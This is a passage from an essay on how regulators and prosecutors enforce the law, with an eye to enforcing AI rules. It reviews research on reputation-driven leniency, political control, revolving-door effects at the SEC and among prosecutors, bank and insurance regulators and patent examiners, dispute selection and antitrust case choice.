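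Suppose that an able regulator's signal is right 90% of the time and a less able one's 60%, and that half of all regulators are able. If everyone follows their signals, outsiders still put a regulator's chance of being able at 50% after a generous decision. A tough decision that proves right raises it to 60%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 20%. An able regulator who is tough can expect an average of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%, so toughness improves her reputation. A less able regulator can expect only 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, so leaving the utility alone is better for her reputation even when she has evidence that she should act.

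She will not always ignore evidence of low costs, because her signal is still better than a coin toss and she gets some satisfaction from being right. With these numbers, she starts ignoring it only if she values a reputation for certain ability at more than about 3.3 times the satisfaction of a correct decision. Even then, she cannot always be generous in equilibrium. If outsiders thought that less able regulators were always generous, any tough decision would prove that she was able, so she would want to make one. She therefore follows evidence of low costs some of the time and is generous despite it the rest of the time, more often so the more her reputation matters to her.

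This applies fairly directly to AI. If an official wrongly accuses a lab of skipping a safety test, the lab will tell every journalist who covers the industry, but if she wrongly drops the matter, the lab will keep quiet and perhaps nobody will find out until something goes badly wrong. An official who doubts her own grasp of the technology has the most to fear from an open dispute with people who understand it better. She will miss violations even if she has no interest in working for the lab.

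Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices, using the length of commissioners' terms. A commissioner with a short term will soon be looking for other work, so she should care more about her reputation and open fewer reviews when utilities' costs are falling. Theories of capture predict the opposite, that longer terms should mean fewer reviews, if they give a company time to build a corrupt relationship with a commissioner.

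The data covered 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of their regulators' terms during that period, mostly by shortening them. Pennsylvania, for instance, cut its terms from ten years to five in 1986. In those five states, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% to 5%, compared with a fall from 57% to 24% in the states that kept long terms. The gap is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is only suggestive.

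Leaver then controlled for differences between companies, commissions and states. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in the chance of a review. The increase was 12 points where operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as the model predicts. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, the version published in 2009, also links longer terms to more reviews and lower household bills. The working paper put the saving at about $20 a year per household for each extra year of term. That looks too high, because it assumes that a home used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. American homes used closer to 9,000, which would make the saving about $6.

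The yearbooks that Leaver relied on did not consistently record whether the commission or the utility had asked for a review, and utilities ask for reviews in order to raise prices. If longer terms had merely encouraged utilities to ask for more reviews, bills should have gone up, but they were lower. It is harder to rule out experience as the explanation, since commissioners who stay longer may get better at the job. Leaver points out that reviews dropped abruptly after states shortened terms, when the sitting commissioners had lost none of their experience. This is a reasonable answer, although it rests on 11 states. The results count against the claim that long terms make regulators softer, but they do not show that nobody was captured, and Leaver warns against reading them as a case for jobs for life.

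The bias also depends on who can complain. Leaver expects it to shrink as more informed groups join the debate, and in the model it disappears if outsiders learn the truth about every decision. If they learn only about the generous mistakes, the less able regulator becomes too tough. Whistleblowers, rival labs and independent testers could all expose a violation an AI enforcer had let pass. After a disaster, people would be looking for missed violations, and a nervous official might well start bringing cases against labs that had complied.

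*Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, argues that the agency's authority rests largely on what its many audiences believe about it. Doctors, scientists, politicians, journalists and drug companies care about different things, such as its technical skill, fairness or devotion to patients. The FDA's standing rose greatly in 1962, when Americans learned that one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. An agency with that history risks more damage to its reputation from approving a dangerous drug than from delaying a good one, because the patients who would have benefited from the good one seldom know it. So fear of criticism made the FDA strict, whereas it made Leaver's commissioners lenient.

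In Carpenter's account, but not Leaver's, a good reputation helps an agency enforce the law, because companies obey an agency they believe is competent without waiting to be sued. An agency may therefore reasonably turn down a case it deserves to win if losing would show other companies that it can be beaten. The AI Office does not yet have such a reputation, which its officials could take as a reason to choose their first contested case very carefully or to keep putting it off.

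### Law, money and political direction

Many political scientists would say that this focus on the psychology of officials is misplaced, because an enforcer can bring only the cases that the law allows, with the staff that her budget pays for, against companies that her political superiors are willing to confront. Some officials want a job in industry, some want to be governor and some want a quiet life. In a large agency these motives may roughly cancel out, whereas a new statute or a budget cut affects the whole agency at once.

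The best evidence for this structural view is how quickly agencies change direction when politicians do. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman examined the output of seven federal agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political pressure. Most of the staff stayed the same over that period, and presumably their career ambitions did too. In a 1983 study of the Federal Trade Commission, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued that an agency which nobody seems to supervise may have learned what its congressional committee wants. If so, a lack of visible interference is weak evidence that an agency is independent.

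Similarly, under the second Trump administration, federal agencies have pulled back from consumer finance and environmental enforcement, and many state attorneys general have stepped up their own. New state laws and larger budgets have helped, especially in California and New York. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "if they're not going to do it, we'll do it." Ambition may well have played a part, but attorneys general were ambitious before 2025 too, whereas the gap in federal enforcement and the states' means to fill it have both grown.

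In the November elections, Democrats took five attorney general offices from Republicans, including those in Texas and Georgia, and eleven new attorneys general will take office in January, according to WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026). The law firm says many of the newcomers have signalled some scepticism about AI. In *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system*, Brown (2026) expects the Democratic victories to affect which alleged crimes states investigate and which lawsuits they file.

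WilmerHale's account also notes that very few voters split their tickets, which complicates the idea that attorneys general sue companies to win votes. In Georgia, the winning candidate's vote share was within a few points of the shares of her party's candidates for other statewide offices. If voters choose by party, a famous lawsuit wins few votes in a general election. It might still win many in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party and need some other way to stand out.

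The structural view also has problems. Spitzer based his Wall Street investigations on New York's Martin Act, which dated from 1921, but earlier attorneys general had the same powers and seldom used them against the largest banks. Wood and Waterman found that appointments were the strongest instrument of political control, ahead of budgets and legislation. This suggests that who holds the job matters a good deal, and perhaps also what that person wants to do next. Epstein, in *Regulatory Pluralism*, finds no evidence that presidents control the administrative law agenda and argues that interest groups largely set it through the legal challenges they bring. This claim is about administrative law generally rather than penalties for safety violations, but it weakens the assumption that agencies simply do what their political superiors want.

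The structural view would be refuted if officials who work under the same law, budget and leadership behaved clearly differently depending on their career prospects. For example, if an office assigned cases to its lawyers at random and those looking for jobs in industry consistently settled for less than their colleagues, the structure could not explain the difference. If researchers kept looking for such differences and found none, the structural view would be much stronger. Leaver's result doesn't clearly support either side. The length of a term is a legal rule, so it is part of the structure, but in Leaver's model it changes what commissioners do only because they are thinking about their reputations afterwards.

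Legal limits can also make officials look timid when they aren't. The AI Office's staff, for example, have to wait out the grace period for older models, however keen they are to act. People have argued for years about whether Ireland's data protection regulator is soft on technology companies, and part of the argument is whether to blame its officials or the law they work under.

A lab can learn something about which pressure dominates at its regulator from the cases the regulator picks, though a single measure can mislead. An agency that never loses in court may be timid, may be padding its totals with easy cases, or may just prepare well. Its mix of small cases, famous defendants, settlements and defeats is more informative.

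| | If enforcers seek higher office | If they need a high case count | If they fear criticism | If law, budgets and politics decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cases | Few, unless they make the news | Many | Only where the breach is undeniable | More or fewer as staffing and instructions change |
| Famous defendants | Sought out | Avoided when the case would take years | Avoided, unless the public is already angry about inaction | Pursued or spared according to who is in power |
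| Settlements | Large, with a press conference | Quick and numerous | Mild enough that the firm won't complain | Tougher when the agency can afford a trial and the law allows heavy penalties |
| Cases lost in court | More, often after the official has moved on | Few | Very few | Vary with the burden of proof and the judges, whoever the enforcer is |

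## Do enforcers go easy on likely employers? Evidence from financial regulation

The SEC is a good place to test the two views, because court records name the lawyers who bring its civil cases. Researchers can look up where those lawyers worked next and compare the ones who left with the ones who stayed. The lawyers who left should have been softer in office if the quid pro quo view is right, and tougher if the skill view is right.

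### SEC lawyers who joined defence firms

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. (The final version appeared in a journal in 2015.) By the middle of 2011, 196 of the lawyers still worked for the SEC, 103 had left for private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. The researchers measured toughness in three ways:

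- how much money the SEC collected;
- whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, which SEC lawyers can encourage by referring it to the Department of Justice;
- whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive, who was likely to fight hard and could make an influential enemy.

They did not count wins, because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can be anything from a near-surrender by the SEC to a complete victory.

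On most of these measures, the lawyers who left for law firms had similar results to the other lawyers, except that they collected more money in cases where the SEC collected any. A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers scored each hiring firm by the number of cases in the sample it had defended. A lawyer whose future firm had defended two cases collected 28% more money than a lawyer whose future firm had defended one. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely.

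The firms that often defended clients against the SEC had the most use for a lawyer who understood the agency or had friends there. If leniency had been the way to get hired, their future recruits should have been the most lenient lawyers in the sample. They were in fact tougher, which supports the skill view. But the finding on chief executives is only marginally significant, and defending two of these cases in eighteen years is weak evidence that a firm specializes in them. When the researchers ranked firms by prestige instead, the results on criminal proceedings and chief executives held up, but the result on money weakened.

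Perhaps the best lawyers get both tougher results and better job offers. Platt (2021), in *The Non-Revolving Door*, cites work by Stephen Choi and Adam Pritchard, who tracked the lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division in 2004 and found that those who had won awards or handled harder cases were more likely to leave. deHaan and colleagues allowed for where each lawyer had studied, how many cases they had handled and how likely a lawyer of that kind was to quit. Their results barely changed, but law school is a rough guide to talent. Which explanation is right matters to a government thinking of closing the revolving door. If the hope of a better job makes people work harder, closing it would weaken enforcement. If the best people are just more likely to leave, closing it might keep some of them, or it might stop them from applying at all.

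Some findings did not fit the overall pattern. Among lawyers who later joined the specialist firms, those in Washington brought fewer cases with criminal proceedings than those elsewhere, although the money collected and the charges against chief executives did not differ. Companies paid less if their defence firms had hired many former SEC lawyers, but they were just as likely to face criminal proceedings or see their chief executive charged. Lawyers bound for law firms charged chief executives less often in their last year in office, but a comparison of 15 of these lawyers with their own earlier records found no difference.

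None of these exceptions is strong evidence on its own. deHaan and colleagues examined three outcomes in about five situations, and chance alone would probably produce one or two such results among roughly fifteen combinations. One of the other results pointed the opposite way, towards more criminal proceedings against local companies. The finding about former SEC lawyers also changed as the study developed. The New York Times' *Study Questions Risk of S.E.C. Revolving Door* (2012) reported on an early draft that had found no sign that firms with many SEC alumni got more lenient outcomes. The Washington result is perhaps the most interesting, since lawyers at headquarters have the best access to senior officials and therefore the most valuable contacts to offer employers.

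No lawyer in the sample joined a firm that she had faced in one of these cases, so the data can't show whether these lawyers were softer on their future employers than on other firms. That is some evidence against crude deals that trade leniency for a job, but an official who had made one would have good reason to avoid such an obvious move.

### The cases that nobody brought

Not everyone accepts that the SEC study supports the skill view. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, called the study interesting and creative but thought its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". The discussion covers how the study measures its two main variables, revolving-door incentives and the quality of oversight.

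Both measures are open to doubt. The study uses a lawyer's actual next job as a proxy for the job she wanted while working on a case. It therefore counts a lawyer who hoped for a law firm offer and never got one as content to stay at the SEC. Each case had more than two SEC lawyers on average, so one tough colleague may have been responsible for a result credited to all of them. The measure of toughness also doesn't show whether a penalty was deserved. A large penalty against a company that had done little wrong would count in favour of the skill view.

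The biggest gap in the evidence is that the data contain only cases the SEC filed. Suppose two investigators each find ten violations, four blatant and six harder to prove. Investigators normally charge the chief executive in every blatant case they bring, but in only a third of the harder ones. The first investigator brings all ten cases and charges the chief executive in six. The second wants a job in the industry, so she drops five of the harder cases and doesn't charge the chief executive in the one she brings. She has still charged the chief executive in four of her five filed cases, so she looks tougher in the data (80% against 60%) even though she was more lenient.

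| | Brings every case | Drops five |
|---|---|---|
| Cases brought | 10 | 5 |
| Chief executives charged | 6 | 4 |
| Share of cases with the chief executive charged | 60% | 80% |

A researcher who could see only the filed cases would conclude that the second investigator was the tougher of the two, even though she had let half of the violators go. (These numbers are invented.)

Most of the lawyers in the sample probably didn't decide whether to sue. At the SEC, one unit investigates, and a separate trial unit usually takes over once the agency has decided to sue. The trial lawyers' names appear in court records, but the investigators and managers who close a case without suing are mostly not named in any public record. The study is therefore better evidence about how hard lawyers fight a case than about the people who decide whether to bring one.

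deHaan and colleagues tried to get at the missing cases indirectly. When a scandal is all over the newspapers, the SEC has little choice but to act, so a lawyer who would normally have dropped the matter would have to show leniency in some other way. They found no softer outcomes in heavily publicised cases. This is ingenious, but a scandal in the newspapers is also where a soft settlement would attract the most criticism, so a careful favour-trader would behave well there anyway.

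A study of filed cases would miss decisions to quash investigations, such as those the SEC made about Robert Allen Stanford, who ran a large Ponzi scheme. In 2010 the SEC's inspector general examined why the agency had failed for years to pursue him. According to the inspector general's report, which Platt quotes, the former head of enforcement in the SEC's Fort Worth office had played a significant part in several of those decisions. After leaving the agency, the official tried three times to represent Stanford, and did so briefly in 2006 until the SEC's ethics office said that it was improper. This does not prove that he was hoping for the work when he helped quash the investigations.

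Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that most SEC staff have very little room for such favours, because they work closely together and their superiors review their work at several levels. Cox and Thomas worry more about the directors who run the main divisions and set the agenda. They found that the SEC had increasingly hired its directors straight from the private sector instead of promoting from within, but they found no measurable sign that this had tilted decisions towards industry. If they are right about where the discretion lies, a study of trial lawyers could find no leniency even if the agency's directors were often lenient.

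### Prosecutors who became partners

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from criminal law. In *From Prosecutor to Partner*, Miller and Curry (2026) studied 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled white-collar cases against companies between 2001 and mid-2025, in 16 districts in or near the largest American legal markets. By the end of the period, 460 of them had left for private practice. A federal prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while a partner in a top law firm earns roughly $550,000, or about $1.9 million if they share in the firm's profits.

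Miller and Curry found that prosecutors who later went into private practice reached a lenient outcome 37% of the time, compared with 30% for other prosecutors, after controlling for company type, area of law, district and year. They counted an outcome as lenient if the prosecutor dismissed or declined the case, or agreed not to prosecute or to put the prosecution on hold. Guilty pleas and trials counted as not lenient. Most of the difference between the two groups came from agreements not to prosecute, which replaced guilty pleas.

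The prosecutors who left also obtained smaller fines, but this result is less certain because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in one of the two versions that control for changes over time. The gap was clearest when one of the country's 500 largest law firms was defending the company. In those cases, the estimated average fine was $49,000 for the future private lawyers and $147,000 for the rest. The future private lawyers did not obtain significantly smaller fines from banks or large public companies overall, so the wealth of big law firms' clients probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Miller and Curry interpret it as prosecutors going easier in front of people who might hire them. They expected the same pattern for lenient outcomes but found only weak evidence of it. The extra leniency in front of large firms was about 5 percentage points, which could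 easily be chance.

Prosecutors do not receive their cases at random, so those who later left might have had weaker ones. To check this, Miller and Curry looked at the 6% of cases in which companies charged together got different results. Even there, the prosecutors who later left were 6 percentage points more lenient, and their fines were about $10,750 smaller. This is a good test because companies in the same case share the same basic facts, but it is imperfect because one company may have planned the fraud while another only went along with it or confessed earlier.

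Miller and Curry do not claim to have shown that the hope of a job caused the leniency. A prosecutor who thinks the government is too hard on companies may both treat them leniently and later enjoy defending them. Miller and Curry also count anyone still in government in 2025 as a stayer, although some will leave later. That probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Quietly reducing fines could weaken deterrence more than occasionally letting a company off. In the earlier example, a lab could gain €200 million by breaking a rule and faces an accurate enforcer with a €600 million fine. Reducing the chance of punishment by 7 percentage points would lower the deterrent from €270 million to €228 million, and the lab would still comply. Cutting the fine to a third, as in the cases with large law firms, would lower the deterrent to €90 million, and the lab would break the rule.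 This is only a rough guide, because the American prosecutors were dealing with far smaller sums.

An older study of prosecutors, by contrast, found no evidence that the job market rewarded going easy on industry. David Zaring, the law professor who defends the revolving door, followed 151 people who were federal prosecutors in Manhattan in 2001, and found that those who left for the private sector had been more productive than their colleagues. Both studies could be right, because a prosecutor might bring many cases and send several executives to prison but still be generous to the companies that employed them. Miller and Curry acknowledge this possibility. They quote Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, who thinks that convicting a senior executive makes a prosecutor's career and that this outweighs whatever small influence the revolving door has.

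### Bank regulators and insurance commissioners

Research on banking has mostly tracked regulatory staff's job moves rather than their decisions. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators and traced their careers from 1988 to 2013. They also counted the most severe orders, such as cease-and-desist orders, that each federal agency issued in each state and year. As mentioned earlier, more people moved during heavy enforcement, but the link with joining a regulator was about six times as strong as the link with leaving one.

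That is what one would expect if agencies simply hire more people when they have more work. The rise in departures was small, and the test is naïve by the paper's own account. The data do not show which regulator issued an order or let a bank off, and the measure of departures includes moves to any private employer, not only to banks. The result counts against a simple story in which regulators keep quiet and wait for a reward, but it provides very little evidence about whether any particular examiner was lenient.

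The CVs provide better evidence about which staff the agencies lose. Regulators with a master's degree, a law degree or a doctorate stayed about two years less than others, in jobs that typically lasted six years. About 88% of the people who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with only about 64% of those who started two decades later. Private employers evidently want educated regulators, which fits the skill view, but it also means agencies keep losing the staff who would be hardest to replace.

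In a related study, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) came closer to individual decisions by comparing the ratings of federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting the same banks. According to Lucca and colleagues, more state regulators left for the private sector when they had given banks harsher ratings. One would expect the opposite if banks rewarded lenient examiners. But we can't tell from this whether a bank ever hired the examiner who had marked it down.

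The evidence on state insurance commissioners looks less reassuring. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) summarises research by Tenekedjieva, who found that 38% of commissioners whose terms ended between 2000 and 2018 moved to the insurance industry. Those commissioners had been more lenient in their financial oversight before they moved, and oversight was stricter where the law limited such moves. A commissioner runs her agency, so she has no superior there to review her decisions, and many of her likely employers are companies she supervises.

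### What a former official is worth to a firm

Researchers can also look at what firms gain when they hire someone from a regulator. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied 994 listed financial firms and found that 31% had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. Share prices rose when firms made such appointments, but investors could have valued either the new executive's understanding of the rules or their ability to get the firm out of trouble. The firms also became less risky afterwards, partly because they put more effort into managing risk. They would have had less reason to do that if they had hired former regulators to protect them from enforcement.

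Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser found a similar rise in share prices when companies appointed former EU commissioners. The rise was larger when the commissioner had recently left office. This suggests that firms value something that goes out of date, as personal contacts and knowledge of current policy both do.

In *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Michael Shen and Samuel Tan report the same thing in a much more routine part of the SEC's work. The agency reviews every listed company's filings at least once every three years and writes to the company if it thinks something needs improving. The company may have to amend an old filing, which is embarrassing, or it may persuade the staff to accept a promise to improve future filings. Shen and Tan looked at the correspondence of 1,384 lawyers between 2005 and 2016, and matched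 companies that used a former SEC lawyer with similar companies that did not.

Companies with a former SEC lawyer negotiated more, and their odds of amending a filing were about 32% lower. For a company that otherwise had a 20% chance of having to amend, that would reduce the chance to about 14.5%. Their shares also performed 3.9 percentage points better after the SEC's letter arrived. These results came from lawyers who had left the SEC more recently, which Shen and Tan think is because those lawyers still knew people there.

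These findings don't show that the lawyers were lenient when they worked for the SEC, since an official can make useful friends at an agency without ever doing a company a favour. A lower rate of amendments isn't necessarily bad either. Some of the SEC's requests may have been unnecessary, and an experienced lawyer would know which ones to resist. But the study does show how the revolving door can weaken enforcement even if everyone behaves well until they leave, because officials still at the agency may go easy on a former colleague.

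In a much broader study, Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American firms between 2000 and 2018, and looked for anyone who had worked for one of 187 federal agencies. In an average year, about half of the firms had at least one such person, and about 18% had one who had joined within two years of leaving government. After a firm hired one of these recent leavers, its chance of winning a government contract in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years earlier. There was no such increase when a firm hired someone who had left government long before.

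Emery and Faccio take this as support for the view that firms are paying for knowledge. But firms were already 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the official arrived, which fits the quid pro quo view better. The job may have been a reward for the contract, although a firm might also hire an official to help carry out a contract it had just won. The increase was also not concentrated among firms that hired the most powerful officials, who would have had the most favours to offer. Some officials have certainly made such bargains. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, went to prison for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease with Boeing, her future employer.

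The knowledge also cost the government money. Firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract after hiring a former official, and when they did, the price rose by 24% more. This happened mainly with simple contracts, which should require the least expertise. However, these results all concern government purchasing, and an official who awards contracts can give firms business, which an enforcer can't. Emery and Faccio did not test whether anyone went easy on a violation.

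### Who joins the SEC, and who never does

Comparing officials who leave with officials who stay cannot reveal cultural capture, because it affects both groups. One way to look for it is to examine where the staff come from.

The direct evidence is mixed. In a smaller set of cases, deHaan and colleagues found no difference in toughness between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that some of the staff who review company accounts were less likely to flag errors. It suggests that a "cooling-off" period might be useful for newly hired regulators, to give their existing ties time to weaken.

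Platt noticed that a whole group of plausible recruits was missing. In the United States, shareholders can sue a company for fraud themselves, and certain law firms specialise in bringing these suits. Their lawyers use many of the same laws and skills as the SEC, and sometimes pursue the same companies. The work also pays well, so one might expect people to move back and forth between these firms and the SEC, as happens in some other fields. At one leading civil rights firm, for instance, five of the 22 lawyers had come from federal agencies.

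SEC enforcement lawyers rarely leave for firms that represent plaintiffs. Platt identified 521 lawyers who worked in the enforcement division in 2015. By the middle of 2020, 384 were still there, 41 had joined defence firms and 20 had gone to financial companies. Only two had joined plaintiffs' firms, neither to work on ordinary shareholder suits. In January 2020, none of the division's senior or middle managers had ever worked for the plaintiffs' side, while 85% had worked for defence firms.

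Platt suggests that SEC lawyers may have absorbed the defence bar's low opinion of shareholder suits. If so, capture could begin with who applies and who gets hired, without anyone changing their behaviour to please a future employer. The pattern also casts some doubt on the skill view. If SEC lawyers leave with general skill in proving fraud, firms that make their living by proving fraud should want to hire them. Contacts inside the SEC, by contrast, are worth much more to a firm that has to negotiate with the agency than to one that sues companies in court.

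More innocent explanations exist. Plaintiffs' firms may prefer to train their own people, and lawyers who dislike class actions may have good reasons. A lawyer can think most shareholder suits waste money and still be a tough public prosecutor. Platt's figures cover careers rather than enforcement decisions, so they show that the SEC draws on a narrow range of backgrounds, but not that it enforces the law less strictly as a result.

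### Why the studies disagree

Patent research offers a useful contrast because the link between the official and the firm is unusually direct. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether to grant companies' patent applications. Emery and Faccio report their main finding, that examiners who grant more patents to a firm are more likely to get a job there. Such hiring is common enough to matter, since firms that have hired at least one examiner file nearly 30% of all patent applications. The pattern is what the quid pro quo view predicts, though some examiners may have sincerely admired the firm's inventions.

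| Officials | Likely employers | What researchers could observe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyers | Law firms | Cases the SEC filed | Tougher if bound for firms that often faced the SEC |
| Federal prosecutors | Law firms | Fines and outcomes, including some cases not prosecuted | Softer on companies |
| Bank regulators | Private employers of all kinds | Job moves | Slightly more departures when enforcement was heavy |
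| Insurance commissioners | Insurers | Financial oversight | Softer before joining the industry |
| Patent examiners | Firms that apply for patents | Decisions on each firm's applications | Firms more often hired examiners who had granted them more patents |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in who is hiring, as the earlier example of an enforcer with twenty-one possible employers instead of three would suggest. The insurers and patent applicants are possible employers that the official also has to judge. A law firm doesn't pay its client's fine and may even earn more when enforcement is tough, because frightened companies need more advice.

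This can't be the whole explanation, because the prosecutors were also heading for law firms and they were softer. The kind of decision may matter as well. The SEC advertises its penalties every year, so a large penalty makes an SEC lawyer's reputation. In a criminal case, most people look at whether the company was convicted, and Miller and Curry suggest that supervisors and journalists pay less attention to the exact size of the fine. An ambitious prosecutor could then push hard for a conviction but accept a smaller fine, since only the defence lawyers will notice. The theory is plausible, but the evidence is patchy. Zaring points out that law firms that hire former Manhattan prosecutors like to boast about the large fines those prosecutors won.

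The missing cases could account for much of the rest. The prosecutors who later left were more lenient mainly because they made more non-prosecution agreements, under which the government normally files no charges. DeHaan and colleagues could see only cases that reached a court. With the same restriction, Miller and Curry would have missed most of that difference. Miller and Curry's data also leave out cases in which prosecutors charged an individual instead of the company.

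SEC lawyers and federal prosecutors may therefore behave in much the same way, with only the prosecutors' leniency showing up in the records. Or the SEC's lawyers may be tougher. To find out, researchers would need to know which companies the SEC investigated but took no action against, and who made each decision. The SEC does not release that information.

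## Bold cases or overreach? Evidence from antitrust

Most studies of financial regulators look for leniency. Antitrust is a better place to look for overreach, because the US government usually has to persuade a judge before it can stop a merger or break up a monopoly, and it sometimes loses in public. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bring these cases.

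### Lawyers who wanted a trial

In the early 1970s the political scientist Suzanne Weaver interviewed Antitrust Division staff, congressional aides and journalists to find out how the division chose its cases. Stricter merger law and a famous prosecution of electrical manufacturers for price-fixing had made antitrust lawyers valuable to law firms, especially those who had tried cases in federal court. A young lawyer who planned to leave therefore had a reason to favour any case that would go to trial, even if another case would do consumers more good. The legal scholar Richard Posner had made a similar argument about the FTC in 1969, and Robert Katzmann's book *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980) supported it with interviews at the agency.

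Suppose a lawyer expects to stay at the agency for four years. If a small complaint about unfair pricing takes eighteen months to reach a hearing, she can try two before she leaves. A structural case, which might seek to break up the largest firms in an industry, could take eight years, so she would spend all her time there reading documents and leave before the trial. The FTC's 1973 case against the major oil companies was even slower. According to *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy*, Pitofsky's 1981 review of Katzmann's book, the case had used 12–14% of the agency's antitrust budget for almost a decade and was still at an early stage of gathering evidence. The FTC dropped it later that year. Few of the lawyers would have stayed until it ended anyway, since only 20 of the 170 in the FTC's competition bureau in 1975 had been there before 1970.

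Katzmann found that senior officials opened some easy cases of little value to consumers because they worried about their lawyers' morale. The agency's economists tended to prefer structural cases. Tollison (1985), in *Public Choice and Antitrust*, attributes this to their longer careers at the agency. Pitofsky, then an FTC commissioner, doubted that the two groups' careers differed so clearly, because many economists were leaving for consulting firms that also valued litigation experience.

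The FTC's choice of cases depended on more than staff ambition. In the early 1960s, about 89% of its competition cases were simple charges under the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discrimination. By the late 1970s the share was 6%, and the agency was suing oil companies and cereal makers. Its lawyers still wanted jobs at law firms, but its leaders wanted bigger cases and Congress had given the agency more money. The earlier preference for small cases also had other causes. The FTC could not bring criminal charges, and until 1965 an old Supreme Court decision had suggested that it could not break up a monopoly.

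The career explanation also doesn't predict much if the same motive can explain both simple and complex cases. A 1981 collection on the FTC, edited by Kenneth Clarkson and Timothy Muris, suggested that lawyers benefited from complex cases because they learned more from them. Weaver and Katzmann relied largely on what people told them, which is good evidence that lawyers wanted trials but weaker evidence that this changed which cases the agencies brought. Their evidence fits the skill view better than the quid pro quo view, since law firms were rewarding lawyers for taking companies to court. But the firms paid for skill in trying cases, which is different from skill in choosing the cases that matter.

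### What a lost case shows

Ambitious enforcers might be expected to lose more often, but defeats are hard to interpret because the cases that reach judgment are an odd sample of all disputes. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why. A trial is expensive, so the two sides will normally settle unless they disagree enough about who would win. Let J be the sum at stake, C the total cost of a trial to both sides and S the total cost of settling. They go to trial if:

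**plaintiff's estimate of its chances − defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chances > (C − S)/J**

Suppose two sides go to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), compare two disputes in which the sides differ equally in how they read the facts. In the first, the plaintiff thinks the defendant's conduct falls exactly on the legal line, so it puts its chances at 50%, while the defendant puts them at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. In the second, the plaintiff thinks the conduct was well within the law. The same difference in reading then produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points, so they don't go to trial. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases, and even an agency with excellent judgement may lose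 many of them.

Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of trials under certain conditions. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for that figure, but strong support for the idea that tried cases are unrepresentative. They reject Priest and Klein's claim that we can infer nothing about the quality of the cases from win rates.

The prediction also changes if one side has more to lose. If defeat would cost a company twice what victory is worth to the agency, the company's estimate of the agency's chances counts double. In the close case above, 50% minus twice 16% is 18%, so the company now settles. It would go to trial only if it thought the agency's chances were below 15%. A company with a huge merger at stake will therefore mostly fight cases it feels sure of winning, and the agency's record will look poor.

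A perfect record can be a worse sign than a mixed one. Richard Posner's *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (1972) values a case at the public benefit of winning it multiplied by the chance of winning. Compare an agency that brings ten safe cases with one that brings ten risky cases of greater value. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ten safe cases | Ten bold cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning each | 95% | 40% |
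| Public benefit of each win | $10m | $50m |
| Expected wins | 9.5 | 4 |
| Expected benefit | $95m | $200m |
| After deducting $10m for each loss | $90m | $140m |
| After deducting $30m for each loss | $80m | $20m |

The bold agency loses six cases out of ten but does more than twice as much good, before counting the cost of its losses. A firm that obeyed the law has to pay lawyers and may have to delay a useful merger, and the loss may set a bad precedent for the agency. With these numbers, the safe cases are the better choice if each loss costs more than about $19 million.

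Luck matters too. An agency that brings ten cases, each with a 40% chance of success, has about a one in six chance of winning two or fewer. That record would look disastrous even if the agency had judged every case correctly. It would help to know how likely officials thought they were to win when they filed, but agencies seldom publish such estimates. Losing six of ten cases would be unsurprising if officials had rated each at 40%, but if they had rated each at 95%, it would suggest that they were overconfident or had misstated their chances.

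### The Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan

While still a law student, Lina Khan became well known for a 2017 article arguing that antitrust law had failed to deal with Amazon. President Biden made her chair of the FTC in June 2021. Khan thought earlier enforcers had been too cautious. An ally quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Khan plans for FTC to take on big business and Big Tech* argued that the agency had to bring new cases to persuade courts to read the law differently.

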